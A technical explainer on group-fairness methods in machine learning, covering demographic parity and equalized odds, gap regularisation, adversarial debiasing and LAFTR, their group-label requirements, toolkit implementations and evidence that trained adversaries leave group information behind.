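# Fair Mixup and Adversarial Debiasing: How They Work and What Group Labels They Need

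## Group fairness, group labels and fairness during training

Adversarial debiasing and Fair Mixup train a classifier so that its predictions depend less on a protected attribute, a characteristic such as sex or race that predictions should not depend on. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, trained a classifier against a second model that was trained to predict the attribute. Chuang and Mroueh (2021), in *Fair Mixup*, blended examples from two groups and penalised changes in the average prediction as the blend shifted from one group to the other. Both methods aim at group fairness, which compares how a model treats different groups of people. They do not address individual fairness, which requires that similar people get similar predictions. Measuring group fairness requires a record of each person's group, and much of the practical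 difficulty with both methods comes from that record.

### The task and three definitions

For example, a lender may want to predict whether applicants will repay their loans. For each past applicant, it has inputs X (income, debts, years in work), an outcome label Y and a group label. Y is 1 if the person repaid and 0 if not. The group label is the recorded value of the protected attribute A, which is 0 or 1 in this example. The predictor, a function f, turns the inputs into a score between 0 and 1, and the lender approves anyone whose score reaches a threshold, such as 0.5.

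Demographic parity requires predictions to be statistically independent of A. For yes-or-no decisions, this means that the lender approves the same share of each group. Equalized odds, which Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), requires independence only among people with the same outcome label. Among applicants who repay, the lender must approve the same share of each group, and likewise among those who default. Equality of opportunity imposes this condition on only one outcome class, normally the people with a claim to the good outcome, here those who repay. The right class depends on the task. A filter for toxic comments does harm when it flags a harmless comment, so the class to protect there is Y = 0.

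The choice between these definitions matters most when base rates differ, meaning that a larger share of one group has a positive outcome label. Hardt and colleagues object that demographic parity then rules out even a perfect predictor, and that it lets a lender choose applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as the approval rates match. Equalized odds avoids both problems, but it assumes the outcome labels are sound. If past discrimination shaped the labels, equal error rates measured against them do little good, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Classification*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*. They also prove that demographic parity and equalized odds cannot both hold when the outcome is yes-or-no, base rates differ and the score carries any information about the outcome.

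Ten invented applicants show how the numbers work. Each row holds one applicant from each group, with no connection between the two.

| Group 0: Y | Score | Approved? | Group 1: Y | Score | Approved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | yes | 1 | 0.8 | yes |
| 1 | 0.8 | yes | 1 | 0.4 | no |
| 1 | 0.7 | yes | 0 | 0.6 | yes |
| 0 | 0.6 | yes | 0 | 0.2 | no |
| 0 | 0.2 | no | 0 | 0.1 | no |

The lender approves four of five people in group 0 and two of five in group 1, so the approval rates differ by 0.40. Among those who repaid, it approves all three people in group 0 and one of two in group 1, a difference of 0.50. Among those who defaulted, it approves one of two in group 0 and one of three in group 1.

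Training methods rarely use these rates directly. A decision changes only when a score crosses the threshold, so its gradient is zero everywhere else and gradient-based training can't use it. Chuang and Mroueh therefore compare average scores, using relaxed measures from *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018). The demographic parity gap, ΔDP, is the absolute difference between the two groups' average scores. The equalized odds gap, ΔEO, is the sum of two such differences, one among people with Y = 1 and one among people with Y = 0. The Y = 1 difference alone is the equality-of-opportunity gap.

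| Criterion | Approval rates (group 0, group 1) | Gap | Average scores (group 0, group 1) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | 0.80, 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.64, 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Equality of opportunity (Y = 1) | 1.00, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80, 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Same comparison for Y = 0 | 0.50, 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.40, 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Equalized odds (sum of the two rows above) | | 0.67 | | 0.30 |

The difference in average scores looks much smaller than the difference in decisions, and it can miss a disparity altogether. In an example from Chuang and Mroueh, 60% of one group scores 1 and the rest 0, while everyone in the other group scores 0.6. Both averages are 0.6, so ΔDP is zero, yet a threshold of 0.5 accepts 60% of the first group and all of the second. As a check, they also average the gap in decisions over nine thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9, which gives about 0.47 for this example (they report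 0.5). Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* that the choice of a single threshold can drastically change the result. Below, "gap" means the difference in average scores unless the text refers to decisions.

### Why deleting the attribute does not work

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", which means removing A from the inputs, because other features usually carry the same information, though no single feature has to carry much of it. *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives the example of visits to Pinterest, which in the United States had a small correlation with being female. One visit is weak evidence of a person's gender, but a whole browsing history contains many such signals, and together they can identify gender fairly accurately. If A helps a model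 predict more accurately, the model will reconstruct it from the remaining features.

Zhang and colleagues constructed a small example. Each data point has a group label r, which is 0 or 1 with equal chance, and a measurement u, which equals r plus random noise. The outcome depends on the same hidden quantity that u measures. Training to minimise prediction loss alone produced a model that adds 0.7u and 0.7r and converts the sum into a probability. Deleting r leaves a model that relies on u, which is on average one unit higher in group 1, so the scores still differ by group. When they kept r and trained for demographic parity, the model learned to use roughly 0.6u − 0.6r. The negative weight on r cancels the average difference in u between the groups, so in this case the model needed r as an input to stop its scores from depending on group.

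### Changing the training: gap regularisation

If deletion fails, a developer can intervene at three stages. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for instance by flipping the outcome labels of borderline cases. Post-processing adjusts a trained model's outputs, for instance by using a different threshold for each group. In-processing, which includes both methods here, changes the training procedure. It is also the most popular of the three. Hort, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers*, counted 341 publications, of which 212 used in-processing, 123 used pre-processing and 56 used post-processing. Some used more than one.

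Enforcing fairness during training lets the developer balance accuracy against fairness as the model learns, which can produce the most useful classifier. However, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan note in *Classification* that the developer needs the raw data and control of the training pipeline, and that a technique often works only for certain kinds of model. Post-processing requires neither the raw data nor control of the pipeline, and it works even when nobody can inspect the model's internals.

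The simplest in-processing method is gap regularisation, which adds the measured gap to the quantity that training minimises:

average prediction loss + λ × ΔDP

The fairness weight λ (lambda) sets how much the gap between groups counts relative to prediction loss. In each training step, the procedure draws a batch of examples from both groups, computes each group's average score, multiplies the absolute difference by λ, adds the prediction loss, and adjusts the model's parameters to lower the total. Chuang and Mroueh drew 500 examples from each group for every batch in their experiments on census data. To target equalized odds, they drew 250 from each combination of group and outcome label and used ΔEO as the gap.

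For the ten loan applicants, the penalty starts at 0.22λ. Some changes reduce both the prediction loss and the gap, such as raising the score of one applicant in group 1 who repaid but scored only 0.4. But the base rates in the table are 0.6 and 0.4, so even a perfect predictor, which gives every repayer 1 and every defaulter 0, has a demographic parity gap of 0.2. Closing that gap means moving some scores away from the correct labels. Using ΔEO in the penalty avoids this particular conflict, because a perfect predictor has an equalized odds gap of zero.

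Chuang and Mroueh derived the penalty's exact effect on a simplified linear model. Without the penalty, the model scores people along the direction in feature space that separates positive from negative examples. Gap regularisation subtracts the part of this direction that also separates the two groups' averages, removing more of it as λ grows. The rest of the direction predicts the outcome without separating the groups on average.

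Gap regularisation is the natural baseline for more elaborate methods. *FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of in-processing methods covering 45,079 experiments, includes versions of it for all three definitions. An adversary or a path of blended examples makes training more complex, so it is justified only if it does better than one extra term in the loss. The main objection to gap regularisation, and the starting point of Fair Mixup, is that a small gap on the training examples does not guarantee a small gap on new people.

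### Four uses of a group label

Papers often state that a method "uses" the protected attribute, which can mean four different things. The differences matter to anyone who has group labels for only some people or is legally restricted in collecting them.

A group label can be a *model input*, in which case the deployed system needs the group label of every person it scores. Zhang and colleagues note that their predictor usually has access to the label but does not strictly need it. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing method does need it, because it adjusts each person's score according to their group.

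A label can also be used in the training loss, as in gap regularisation, where it sorts the training examples into two averages. The finished predictor may not take the label as an input. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) criticise this use of labels in training but not at prediction in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* In their synthetic hiring data, past hiring depended only on work experience, of which men had 11 years on average and women 5. An ordinary classifier relied on experience and therefore selected more men. A classifier trained for parity, without sex as an input, brought the hiring rates for men and women close together by relying on hair length. It accepted some long-haired men and rejected some short-haired women whom the ordinary classifier would have hired, although the method was supposed to help women. The paper also proves that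 applying a separate threshold to each group, which requires access to the attribute, is at least as accurate at the same hiring rates.

Group labels may also be needed for *choosing among trained models*, the use that descriptions of a method most easily leave out. A developer trains many versions, with different fairness weights, random starting points or stopping times, and keeps one based on its performance on validation examples, which are not used in training. If the developer also considers the gap between groups when choosing, the validation examples need group labels too.

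The final step is to *test the result* on examples that were not used for training or selection. Measuring any gap in this section requires group labels for the people being tested on, and measuring the equalized odds gap also requires their outcome labels. This applies to every method, even one that trains without group labels.

### Trade-off curves

Each value of the fairness weight produces a different model, so a single result is weak evidence about a method. One method can look fairer than another only because it was trained with a larger weight. Researchers therefore train a model at each of several weights, measure its predictive performance and its gap on test examples, and plot each model as a point. Connecting the points gives a trade-off curve.

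The curve starts at λ = 0, which is ordinary training. When λ is very large, the penalty dominates, and training pushes the gap on the training examples towards zero even where this reduces predictive performance. The most informative part of the curve is between these extremes, and one method beats another where it predicts better at the same gap. Chuang and Mroueh measure predictive performance with average precision, which summarises how well the scores rank positive examples above negative ones across all thresholds. On the census data, they retrained every model ten times on fresh random splits and plotted the means.

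This way of comparing methods assumes that increasing the weight reliably shrinks the gap. Han and colleagues tested this over 13,110 runs and found that it generally held, except for adversarial debiasing, where the weight is called alpha. A developer who picks the best-looking point on the finished plot has used the test examples for selection, and can expect that model to do somewhat worse on new people.

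### Three datasets

Chuang and Mroueh drew their curves on three public datasets that many other fairness papers also use.

**Adult** contains 48,842 people with 14 attributes each, and the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Retiring Adult* (Ding, Hardt and colleagues, 2021) traced the records to a 1994 supplement of the US Current Population Survey. It found that the $50,000 threshold was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall but the 89th among women, so a model can be right about roughly 89% of the women by predicting the negative label for all of them. When Ding and colleagues lowered the threshold towards $25,000, enforcing demographic parity reduced accuracy significantly more. This is a reason to distrust results on Adult that show fairness with little loss of accuracy.

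**CelebA** has more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with 40 hand-labelled yes-or-no attributes, including gender. The tasks are to predict whether a face is smiling, has wavy hair or is "attractive". Chuang and Mroueh call classifiers of such subjective attributes unethical and use the "attractive" task only as an illustration. The differences between groups are large. With ordinary training, Han and colleagues measured a gap of 52 percentage points between decisions for men and women on "attractive", compared with 17 points for income on Adult.

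**Jigsaw** is a collection of nearly two million online comments rated for toxicity. *A benchmark for toxic comment classification on Civil Comments dataset* (2023) describes how annotators also answered questions about some 450,000 of them, such as which genders or races the comment refers to. The group label describes the people a comment mentions, not its author. Chuang and Mroueh kept the 22,835 comments that mention Black or Asian people. Of those mentioning Black people, 18.8% count as toxic, compared with 6.4% of those mentioning Asian people. In the benchmark by Han and colleagues, ordinary training on Jigsaw left a gap in decisions by race of only 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of 2.3 over ten runs, so a modest improvement is hard to tell from chance.

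## Adversarial debiasing: training a predictor against an adversary

Gap regularisation measures unfairness with a fixed formula, the difference between two group averages. Adversarial debiasing instead uses a second model, the adversary, which learns during training to guess each person's group from the predictor's score. If the scores improve the adversary's guesses, they depend on the group, and training adjusts the predictor to make the guesses worse. Zhang and colleagues borrowed this setup from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

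### One training step

The predictor has weights W and a task loss, which is low when its scores match the outcome labels. The adversary has weights U and a loss of its own, which is low when it gives a high probability to each person's true group. One training step goes as follows:

1. The predictor scores a batch of training examples.
2. The adversary takes each score and returns a probability that the person belongs to group 1.
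3. The adversary's weights move in the direction that lowers its loss, so it should guess slightly better next time.
4. The predictor's weights move in a direction meant to lower the task loss and raise the adversary's loss.

The loop repeats for every batch. After training, the developer discards the adversary and deploys the predictor alone.

Step 4 works because the adversary's loss depends on the scores, which depend on the predictor's weights, W. Backpropagation can therefore compute how each weight affects that loss. The adversary is given scores instead of yes-or-no decisions because the decisions have no useful gradient.

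In the example of the ten loan applicants, suppose an adversary guesses group 0 for scores at or above the lender's threshold of 0.5 and group 1 for lower scores. It is right about seven of the ten. If it gives each guess a probability of 0.7, its average log loss is 0.61. An adversary that ignores the score and always gives a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69. The difference, 0.08, measures how much the score helps the adversary predict the group. Raising the score of the rejected repayer in group 1 from 0.4 to 0.6 would make the first adversary guess that applicant's group wrong, which would reduce the difference.

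### What the adversary sees

The fairness criterion determines the adversary's inputs. For demographic parity, the adversary receives only the score. If even the best possible adversary can't predict the group better with the score than without it, the scores are independent of the group.

For equalized odds, the adversary receives the score and the outcome label Y. When base rates differ, Y alone carries some information about the group. Three of the five people who repaid are in group 0 and three of the five who defaulted are in group 1, so an adversary given only Y can correctly guess the group of six of the ten people. The predictor can't change that. Adding the lender's decision raises the count to seven, because the only repayer the lender rejects is in group 1. Training for equalized odds penalizes only this extra information.

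For equality of opportunity, the adversary trains only on examples from one outcome class, such as people who repaid. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2017) studied this choice in *Data Decisions and Theoretical Implications when Adversarially Learning Fair Representations*. They imagine a model that flags dangerous content and should not be biased by topic. If the adversary trains only on harmless content, the model can still use topic-specific signs of danger, such as particular slurs, but should not treat harmless content differently by topic. On the Adult dataset, they found that training the adversary on high earners did most to equalise results for high earners, and likewise for low earners. Training on both improved all of their fairness measures.

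### The predictor's update

The predictor has two aims that can conflict, and Zhang and colleagues' main technical contribution is a rule for combining them. Let g be the gradient of the task loss with respect to the predictor's weights, and h the gradient of the adversary's loss with respect to the same weights. Ordinary training moves the weights in the direction opposite to g. Adversarial debiasing moves them opposite to

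g − proj(g) − αh

where proj(g), the projection of g on h, is the part of g that lies along h. Its formula is (g·h / h·h) × h, or zero if h is zero. Subtracting it removes the part of the task update that would change the adversary's loss. The last term then pushes the adversary's loss up, with a strength set by the fairness weight α (alpha).

Suppose the predictor has two weights, with g = (2, 2), h = (1, 0) and α = 0.5. Lowering the first weight reduces both losses, which improves the predictions but also makes the group easier to guess. The projection of g on h is (2, 0), so the full expression is (2, 2) − (2, 0) − (0.5, 0) = (−0.5, 2). The weights move in the opposite direction, by (0.5, −2) per unit of step size. Without the projection, the expression is (1.5, 2) and the weights move by (−1.5, −2). For small steps, the dot products of each movement with g and h accurately give the changes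 in the two losses.

| | With projection | Without projection |
|---|---|---|
| Movement of the weights | (0.5, −2) | (−1.5, −2) |
| Change in the adversary's loss | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| Change in the task loss | −3 | −7 |

Without the projection, the predictor's update lowers the adversary's loss even though α is positive. The projection makes that loss rise by α times the squared length of h, whatever the task gradient is, but the task loss then falls by 3 instead of 7.

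The projection is equivalent to adding (g·h)/(h·h) to α at each step, which raises α from 0.5 to 2.5 in this example. Without the projection, a fixed α would have to exceed 2 to keep the update from helping the adversary, and this threshold changes from batch to batch.

The rule also removes the projection when the two aims agree, which slows progress on both. If g were (−2, 2), raising the first weight would improve the predictions and make the group harder to guess. A step that kept the projection would raise the adversary's loss by 2.5 and lower the task loss by 9. Removing it reduces those changes to 0.5 and 5. The guarantee that the adversary never gains applies only to small, plain gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues trained with Adam, an optimiser that rescales the step separately for each weight, and a rescaled step can still help the adversary.

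When the adversary does not use the score, h is zero and the predictor trains as usual. This is correct if the scores are independent of the group, but h is also zero if the adversary has failed to learn, and then nothing in training pushes the predictor to be fair. Zhang and colleagues prove that the predictor meets the chosen criterion if training converges with a strong enough adversary, but they concede that most neural networks do not satisfy the proof's assumptions.

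The same update works when the protected attribute is continuous. Zhang and colleagues applied it to analogies such as "man is to woman as he is to what?", using word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers. They measured gender as a position along one direction in the embedding space. The predictor learned a single vector w, which determined what to subtract from the usual answer, while a linear adversary tried to recover the answer's gender component. Training with the adversary raised the inner product between w and the gender direction from 0.08, which is nearly perpendicular, to 0.55. For "he is to she as doctor is to what?", "surgeon" and "physician" joined the nine closest answers and "nanny" and "maid" were no longer among them, but "nurse" was still the closest.

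### The adversary and schedule for Adult

For equalized odds on the Adult income data, Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression as the predictor and an adversary with a few learned numbers. The adversary first sharpens the predictor's score by converting it to log-odds, multiplying by 1 + |c|, where c is a learned number, and converting the result back to a value s between 0 and 1. When c is zero, s equals the original score. As |c| grows, s approaches the decision, which is 1 for scores above 0.5 and 0 for scores below. With a multiplier of 10, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. Adding 1 to |c| keeps the multiplier from reaching zero. At zero, every s would be 0.5, and the adversary could get stuck ignoring the score.

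Sharpening lets the adversary detect disparities that don't show up in average scores. In Chuang and Mroueh's example, both groups average 0.6, but one group's scores are all 0 or 1, while everyone in the other scores 0.6. A logistic adversary given the raw scores learns nothing, because it can only exploit a difference in averages. With the multiplier of 10, the first group still averages 0.6 but the second averages 0.98, so the adversary can tell them apart.

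The adversary then computes its guess from a weighted sum of three inputs, s, sY and s(1 − Y), plus a constant. For someone with Y = 1 the inputs are s, s and 0, and for someone with Y = 0 they are s, 0 and s. The adversary can therefore use a different relationship between score and group for each outcome, as equalized odds requires. Zhang and colleagues describe the adversary as general enough for any yes-or-no outcome and attribute, but the formula limits how it can use Y. When sharpening is strong, s is close to 0 for everyone the predictor classifies as a low earner. All three inputs are then close to 0, so the adversary must make nearly the same guess for a misclassified high earner as for a correctly classified low earner. Adding Y as a separate input would remove this restriction.

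At first, training with this setup got stuck in local minima, settings that no small change improves, and the resulting models were often closer to demographic parity than to equalized odds. Zhang and colleagues found that increasing α during training helped. They set α to the square root of t, where t counts the training steps, so it was 1 at the first step, 10 at the hundredth and 100 at the ten-thousandth. The predictor could then learn the task while α was small, before fairness came to dominate.

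A growing α would eventually make the updates too large, so they also made the predictor's step size proportional to 1/t. The product of the two, which controls how far the fairness term moves the weights, therefore shrinks as 1/√t, falling to a tenth of its initial value by the hundredth step. Even so, they describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy" and say that wrong settings quickly make training diverge.

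The schedule complicates the trade-off curves that researchers use to compare methods, because α changes during training and its final value depends on the number of steps. To draw a curve, a developer has to vary a multiplier on the square root across runs and keep the number of steps fixed.

### Adversaries that read internal features

Zhang and colleagues' adversary takes the predictor's output as its input. In the main variant, which is older, the adversary instead takes the predictor's internal features, the intermediate numbers that a neural network computes from its inputs and then uses to compute the score. The part of the network that produces the features is the encoder. The adversary is trained to predict the group from all the features, and the encoder is trained to produce features that make this difficult.

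The technique came from domain adaptation, the problem of using a model on data that differ from its training data. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) considered cases where a developer has labels for one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, but wants to classify another kind. They trained an adversary to predict the kind of image from an encoder's features, while the encoder learned features that were useful for the task but did not reveal the kind of image. This becomes a fairness method when the adversary predicts a protected attribute instead.

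Ganin and Lempitsky implemented adversarial training with a *gradient reversal layer* between the encoder and the adversary. The layer passes features forward unchanged but multiplies the gradients flowing back by −λ, where λ is the fairness weight in the fairness version. Training therefore updates the adversary's weights to lower its loss and the encoder's weights to raise that loss. Without the sign change, the encoder would learn to make the groups easier to distinguish. Standard software can train the whole network in one pass.

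Gradient reversal has no projection term. With the gradients from the worked example and λ = 0.5, it gives the right-hand column of the table, where the adversary's loss falls by 1.5. Implementations also differ in what the weight controls. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (2015), a fuller treatment of the method, λ also scales the adversary's update, so a small λ slows the adversary's learning.

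Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought the idea to fairness. Their loss has three parts, each with its own weight:

- the error of a decoder, a network that tries to reconstruct the original inputs from the features
- the adversary's success in guessing the group
- the predictor's error on the task

The encoder's loss must include the task error or the decoder's error as well as the adversary's term, since otherwise the encoder could defeat the adversary by giving everyone the same features. The decoder helps preserve general information for later uses, so a developer with only one task can set the weight on its error to zero. Only the task error requires outcome labels, so data from people without them can still be used in the rest of the loss.

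Edwards and Storkey alternated the updates, training the adversary on one batch and the encoder, decoder and predictor on the next. They found that the key difficulty was balancing the two sides, because the encoder gets only weak gradients if the adversary is too good and uninformative ones if it is too poor. Skipping updates according to the adversary's accuracy sometimes improved the results. For instance, they skipped the adversary's update when its accuracy was above 90% and the encoder's when that accuracy was below 60%.

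Beutel and colleagues used gradient reversal on a network with one hidden layer of 128 units. The predictor and the adversary drew their batches from separate streams of data, so the adversary could train on one outcome class while the predictor trained on everyone. The adversary's stream can also be much smaller, so not every training example needs a group label. When the adversary's examples contained equal numbers of men and women, fairness improved much more and varied less between runs than when they matched the Adult dataset, which is about two thirds men, but accuracy fell further.

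### LAFTR

Madras and colleagues kept Edwards and Storkey's encoder, decoder, predictor and adversary, but changed how the adversary's success enters the loss. They called the result LAFTR, for Learned Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations. For demographic parity, the adversary tries to maximise

1 − (average error in group 0 + average error in group 1)

where the error for each person is the absolute difference between the adversary's output and the true group label. A perfect adversary scores 1. An adversary that gives everyone the same answer scores 0, whatever the answer is. For equalized odds, the adversary also receives Y, and the formula becomes 2 minus the sum of four averages, one for each combination of group and outcome. Equality of opportunity uses only the two averages for the chosen outcome class.

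Earlier feature adversaries used log loss averaged over everyone, which gives a weaker signal when one group is small. Suppose 20% of group 0 and 80% of group 1 have some feature. Knowing the feature lowers the adversary's best achievable log loss by 0.19 if the groups are equally large, but by only 0.07 if group 1 makes up a tenth of the data, although the disparity is the same. LAFTR's formula uses absolute error and counts each group equally, so it gives 0.6 in both cases. Beutel and colleagues' balanced batches address the same problem through sampling. Madras and colleagues acknowledge that absolute error can be difficult to optimise with gradients.

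They chose the formula because of its link to the gap between groups. In the loan example, an adversary could guess group 0 for everyone the lender approves. Its average error would be 0.2 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1, so it would score 0.4, which equals the gap in approval rates. In the same way, an adversary that reads the features can copy any yes-or-no classifier built on them. The best adversary's score is therefore at least as large as the gap of every such classifier, so reducing that score lowers the maximum gap any of them can have.

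The same reasoning exposes a weakness in output adversaries. Madras and colleagues point out that if their adversary received only the predictor's decisions and the outcome labels, the best adversary's score would equal the gap. Training against it would be gap regularisation with an extra model to train. Zhang and colleagues' method is not entirely equivalent to this, since it uses a different loss and its adversary receives scores, whose distributions can differ between groups even when their averages match. But an output adversary justifies the added difficulty of training it only if it detects more than a difference in averages.

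### What each form protects

An output adversary acts on one set of scores, so the features can still carry group information. A feature adversary is meant to remove that information earlier, so that any classifier built on the features will treat the groups similarly. Madras and colleagues have in mind an organisation that sells or shares data with others who may not care about fairness, or may even want to discriminate.

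| Source | What the adversary reads | Adversary's loss | How the fairness term enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Score, plus Y for equalized odds | Left open in the general method | Projection, then α times the adversary's gradient |
| Edwards and Storkey | Features | Log loss over all examples | Weighted term in a joint loss, alternating updates |
| Beutel and colleagues | Features, for a chosen set of examples | Log loss over those examples | Gradient reversal |
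| Madras and colleagues | Features, plus Y for equalized odds | Absolute error averaged within each group | Weighted term in a joint loss, alternating updates |

Madras and colleagues tested the difference on health records of more than 60,000 patients, with age (above or below 70) as the protected attribute. They trained an encoder against an equalized odds adversary, froze it, and then trained classifiers with no fairness term on its features for ten new tasks. Each task was to predict whether a patient had filed an insurance claim for a particular condition. The equalized odds gap, averaged over the ten tasks, was 0.16 with LAFTR's features, 0.25 with features from a model trained against an output adversary, and 0.26 for classifiers trained on the raw data. LAFTR had the smallest gap of the five methods on seven of the tasks.

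They also trained a new network to predict the age group from each set of features. It was right 78.7% of the time with features from the output-adversary model, the same as with features trained without any fairness term. With LAFTR's features it was right 76.1% of the time, compared with 74% for always guessing the larger group. So the output adversary had left the group information in place, and LAFTR had removed much but not all of it. These results come from one dataset, and the comparison favours LAFTR because an output adversary is trained to protect only its own task.

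For a single fixed task, a feature adversary may be stricter than fairness requires. Beutel and colleagues note that removing group information from the features appears to be a stronger condition than equalising outcomes, and may reduce accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' constructed example, the inputs u and r both reveal the group, but a score based on u − r does not. An output adversary would not penalise that score, but a feature adversary that read u and r separately would penalise the model even though its predictions satisfy demographic parity.

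The feature adversary's task is also harder. An output adversary receives one number per person, or two if Y is included, and Zhang and colleagues suggest that a very simple model is enough when the outcome and attribute are discrete. A feature adversary has to search many numbers for any combination that reveals the group, and if it is too weak, it will miss combinations that a later classifier could use.

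### What current toolkits implement

The best-known fairness toolkits implement the output form. In Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, the adversary receives the predictor's scores for demographic parity, and both the scores and Y for equalized odds. Fairlearn offers only these two criteria, not equality of opportunity. By default, it keeps α constant at 1.0 instead of following Zhang and colleagues' schedule.

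Fairlearn's guide, *Adversarial Mitigation*, warns that training is difficult and that the predictor may end up giving everyone the same answer. In its first example on Adult, which trains for demographic parity with a constant α, the selection rates for women and men differed by 49 percentage points. In a second example, which sets α to 0.3 times the square root of the step count and gradually lowers the learning rate, the difference was 13 points. It also used a larger network and trained for longer, so the improvement can't be attributed to the schedules alone. The code would have stopped training early if the difference had fallen below 3 points with acceptable accuracy, but the run never met those conditions.

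AIF360, another open-source toolkit, uses a constant weight of 0.1 by default and offers the square-root schedule as an option. Its documentation describes an adversary that works from the predictions, which suggests demographic parity, and *BiMi Sheets* (Defrance, Bied and colleagues, 2025) classifies version 0.6.1 as targeting demographic parity. But in the source code of version 0.2.3, the adversary receives s, sY and s(1 − Y), the inputs that Zhang and colleagues used for equalized odds. Anyone using the toolkit for demographic parity should check which inputs their version passes to the adversary.

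That code also computes the projection separately for each array of weights instead of once for all of them together. A small plain gradient step still raises the adversary's loss, but the separate projections remove at least as much of the predictor's task gradient as a single projection would, and usually more.

Tools with similar names can use different forms of the method. The *adversarial bias mitigator* in AllenNLP, a language-processing library, follows Zhang and colleagues in computing predictor updates that do not help the adversary. Critical Data's *Adversarial Debiasing* cites the same paper but applies gradient reversal to embeddings, which is the feature form. The Alan Turing Institute's *Adversarial Debiasing* page also describes an adversary that takes the predictor's internal representations as input.

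## Does a fooled adversary mean a fair predictor?

The case for adversarial debiasing depends on two claims. The first is that scores are independent of the group if even the best possible adversary can't predict the group any better with them than without them. The second is that training produces such scores. Zhang and colleagues offer a proof of each claim, but other researchers have repeatedly recovered group information that a trained adversary missed.

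### The entropy argument

The entropy of the protected attribute, H(A), measures how uncertain a person's group is to someone who has not seen the score. It is the lowest average log loss an adversary can achieve by giving everyone the same probability of being in group 1. For two equally large groups, it is 0.693. An adversary that sees the score minimizes its average loss by predicting the true share of people with that score who belong to group 1. That minimum loss is the conditional entropy, H(A | score).

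Conditional entropy is never higher than entropy, and the two are equal only if the score and the group are independent. Any dependence would let the best adversary bring its loss below H(A), so if that adversary's loss is exactly H(A), the predictor satisfies demographic parity.

For equalized odds, the adversary also sees the outcome label Y, and the baseline becomes H(A | Y). If even the best adversary can't get its loss below that baseline, the score is independent of the group among people with the same outcome label. For the ten loan applicants, H(A) is 0.693, and seeing the lender's decision lowers the best possible loss to 0.607, so the decision violates demographic parity. The best possible loss is 0.673 with Y alone and 0.555 with both Y and the decision, so the decision also violates equalized odds.

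The argument holds only if the adversary's loss exactly equals the entropy baseline. Suppose a lender approves 57% of one group and 43% of another group of equal size. The best adversary's loss is 0.683, only 0.01 below the baseline, even though the approval rates differ by 14 percentage points.

The full guarantee also requires the best possible adversary. Zhang and colleagues note that fooling an adversary limited to linear regression shows only that the score has no linear relationship with the group.

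### What training has to achieve

The convergence proof concerns the adversary's loss, L(W, U), which depends on the predictor's weights W and the adversary's weights U. It has four premises:

- L is smooth, convex in U and concave in W. Convexity means that when the adversary can't improve by a small step, it can't improve at all. Concavity means the same for the predictor's attempts to raise L.
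- Some weights W₀ make the predictor give everyone the same score.
- Some weights U₀ make the adversary ignore the score, and no others do better when everyone's score is the same.
- Both models converge, to weights W\* and U\*.

The proof is a chain of comparisons:

L(W\*, U₀) ≥ L(W\*, U\*) ≥ L(W₀, U\*) ≥ L(W₀, U₀) = L(W\*, U₀)

The first step holds because the adversary has converged and can't do better by switching to U₀. The second holds because the predictor has converged and can't raise the loss by moving towards W₀. The third holds because U₀ is the best adversary against a constant score, and the last because an adversary that doesn't use the score has the same loss whatever the predictor does. The chain begins and ends with the same quantity, so all its terms are equal. The trained adversary therefore does no better than one that doesn't use the score.

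A fooled adversary means a fair predictor under two further conditions. The adversary must be able to represent the best possible guess, and the training set must be large enough for the result to hold on new data. A predictor that gives everyone the same score is also fair in this sense, so the result doesn't guarantee accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues admit that convexity and concavity fail in most uses of neural networks, and that convergence is hard to guarantee in theory or in practice. Concavity can also fail without a neural network. If a logistic adversary takes the log-odds from a logistic predictor as input, the adversary's loss is convex in the predictor's weights, but the proof needs it to be concave.

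The method can still work when the proof does not apply. On the Adult test set, debiasing reduced the difference between men's and women's false positive rates from 6.7 to 0.5 percentage points, and the difference in false negative rates from 8.2 to 1.1. Neither remaining difference was statistically significant, but the test set contained only 590 high-income women, so the true difference in false negative rates could still be about five points.

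### Testing with a fresh attacker

A developer can test the assumption that the adversary is strong by freezing the trained model and training a new classifier, the attacker, to predict the group. Elazar and Goldberg (2018) did this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, using an encoder that turned tweets into features. The two tasks were to predict whether a tweet had contained a positive or negative emoji and whether it had mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the author's race, gender and age, with race inferred from location and wording. Each dataset had about 160,000 training tweets and equal numbers in each group, so guessing at random would be right 50% of the time.

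During training, an adversary received the features through a gradient reversal layer, and its accuracy fell to around 50%. The attacker had the same architecture and trained on the same tweets, but it was more accurate in every case.

| Task and attribute | Attacker's accuracy, ordinary training | Attacker's accuracy, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mention, race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
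| Mention, gender | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mention, age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

Because the groups are equally large, a classifier that copied the attacker's guesses would have a demographic parity gap of twice the attacker's accuracy minus one, or 12 points at 56.0% accuracy and 26 points at 63.1%. Judging by the adversary's own accuracy, one would have expected almost no gap.

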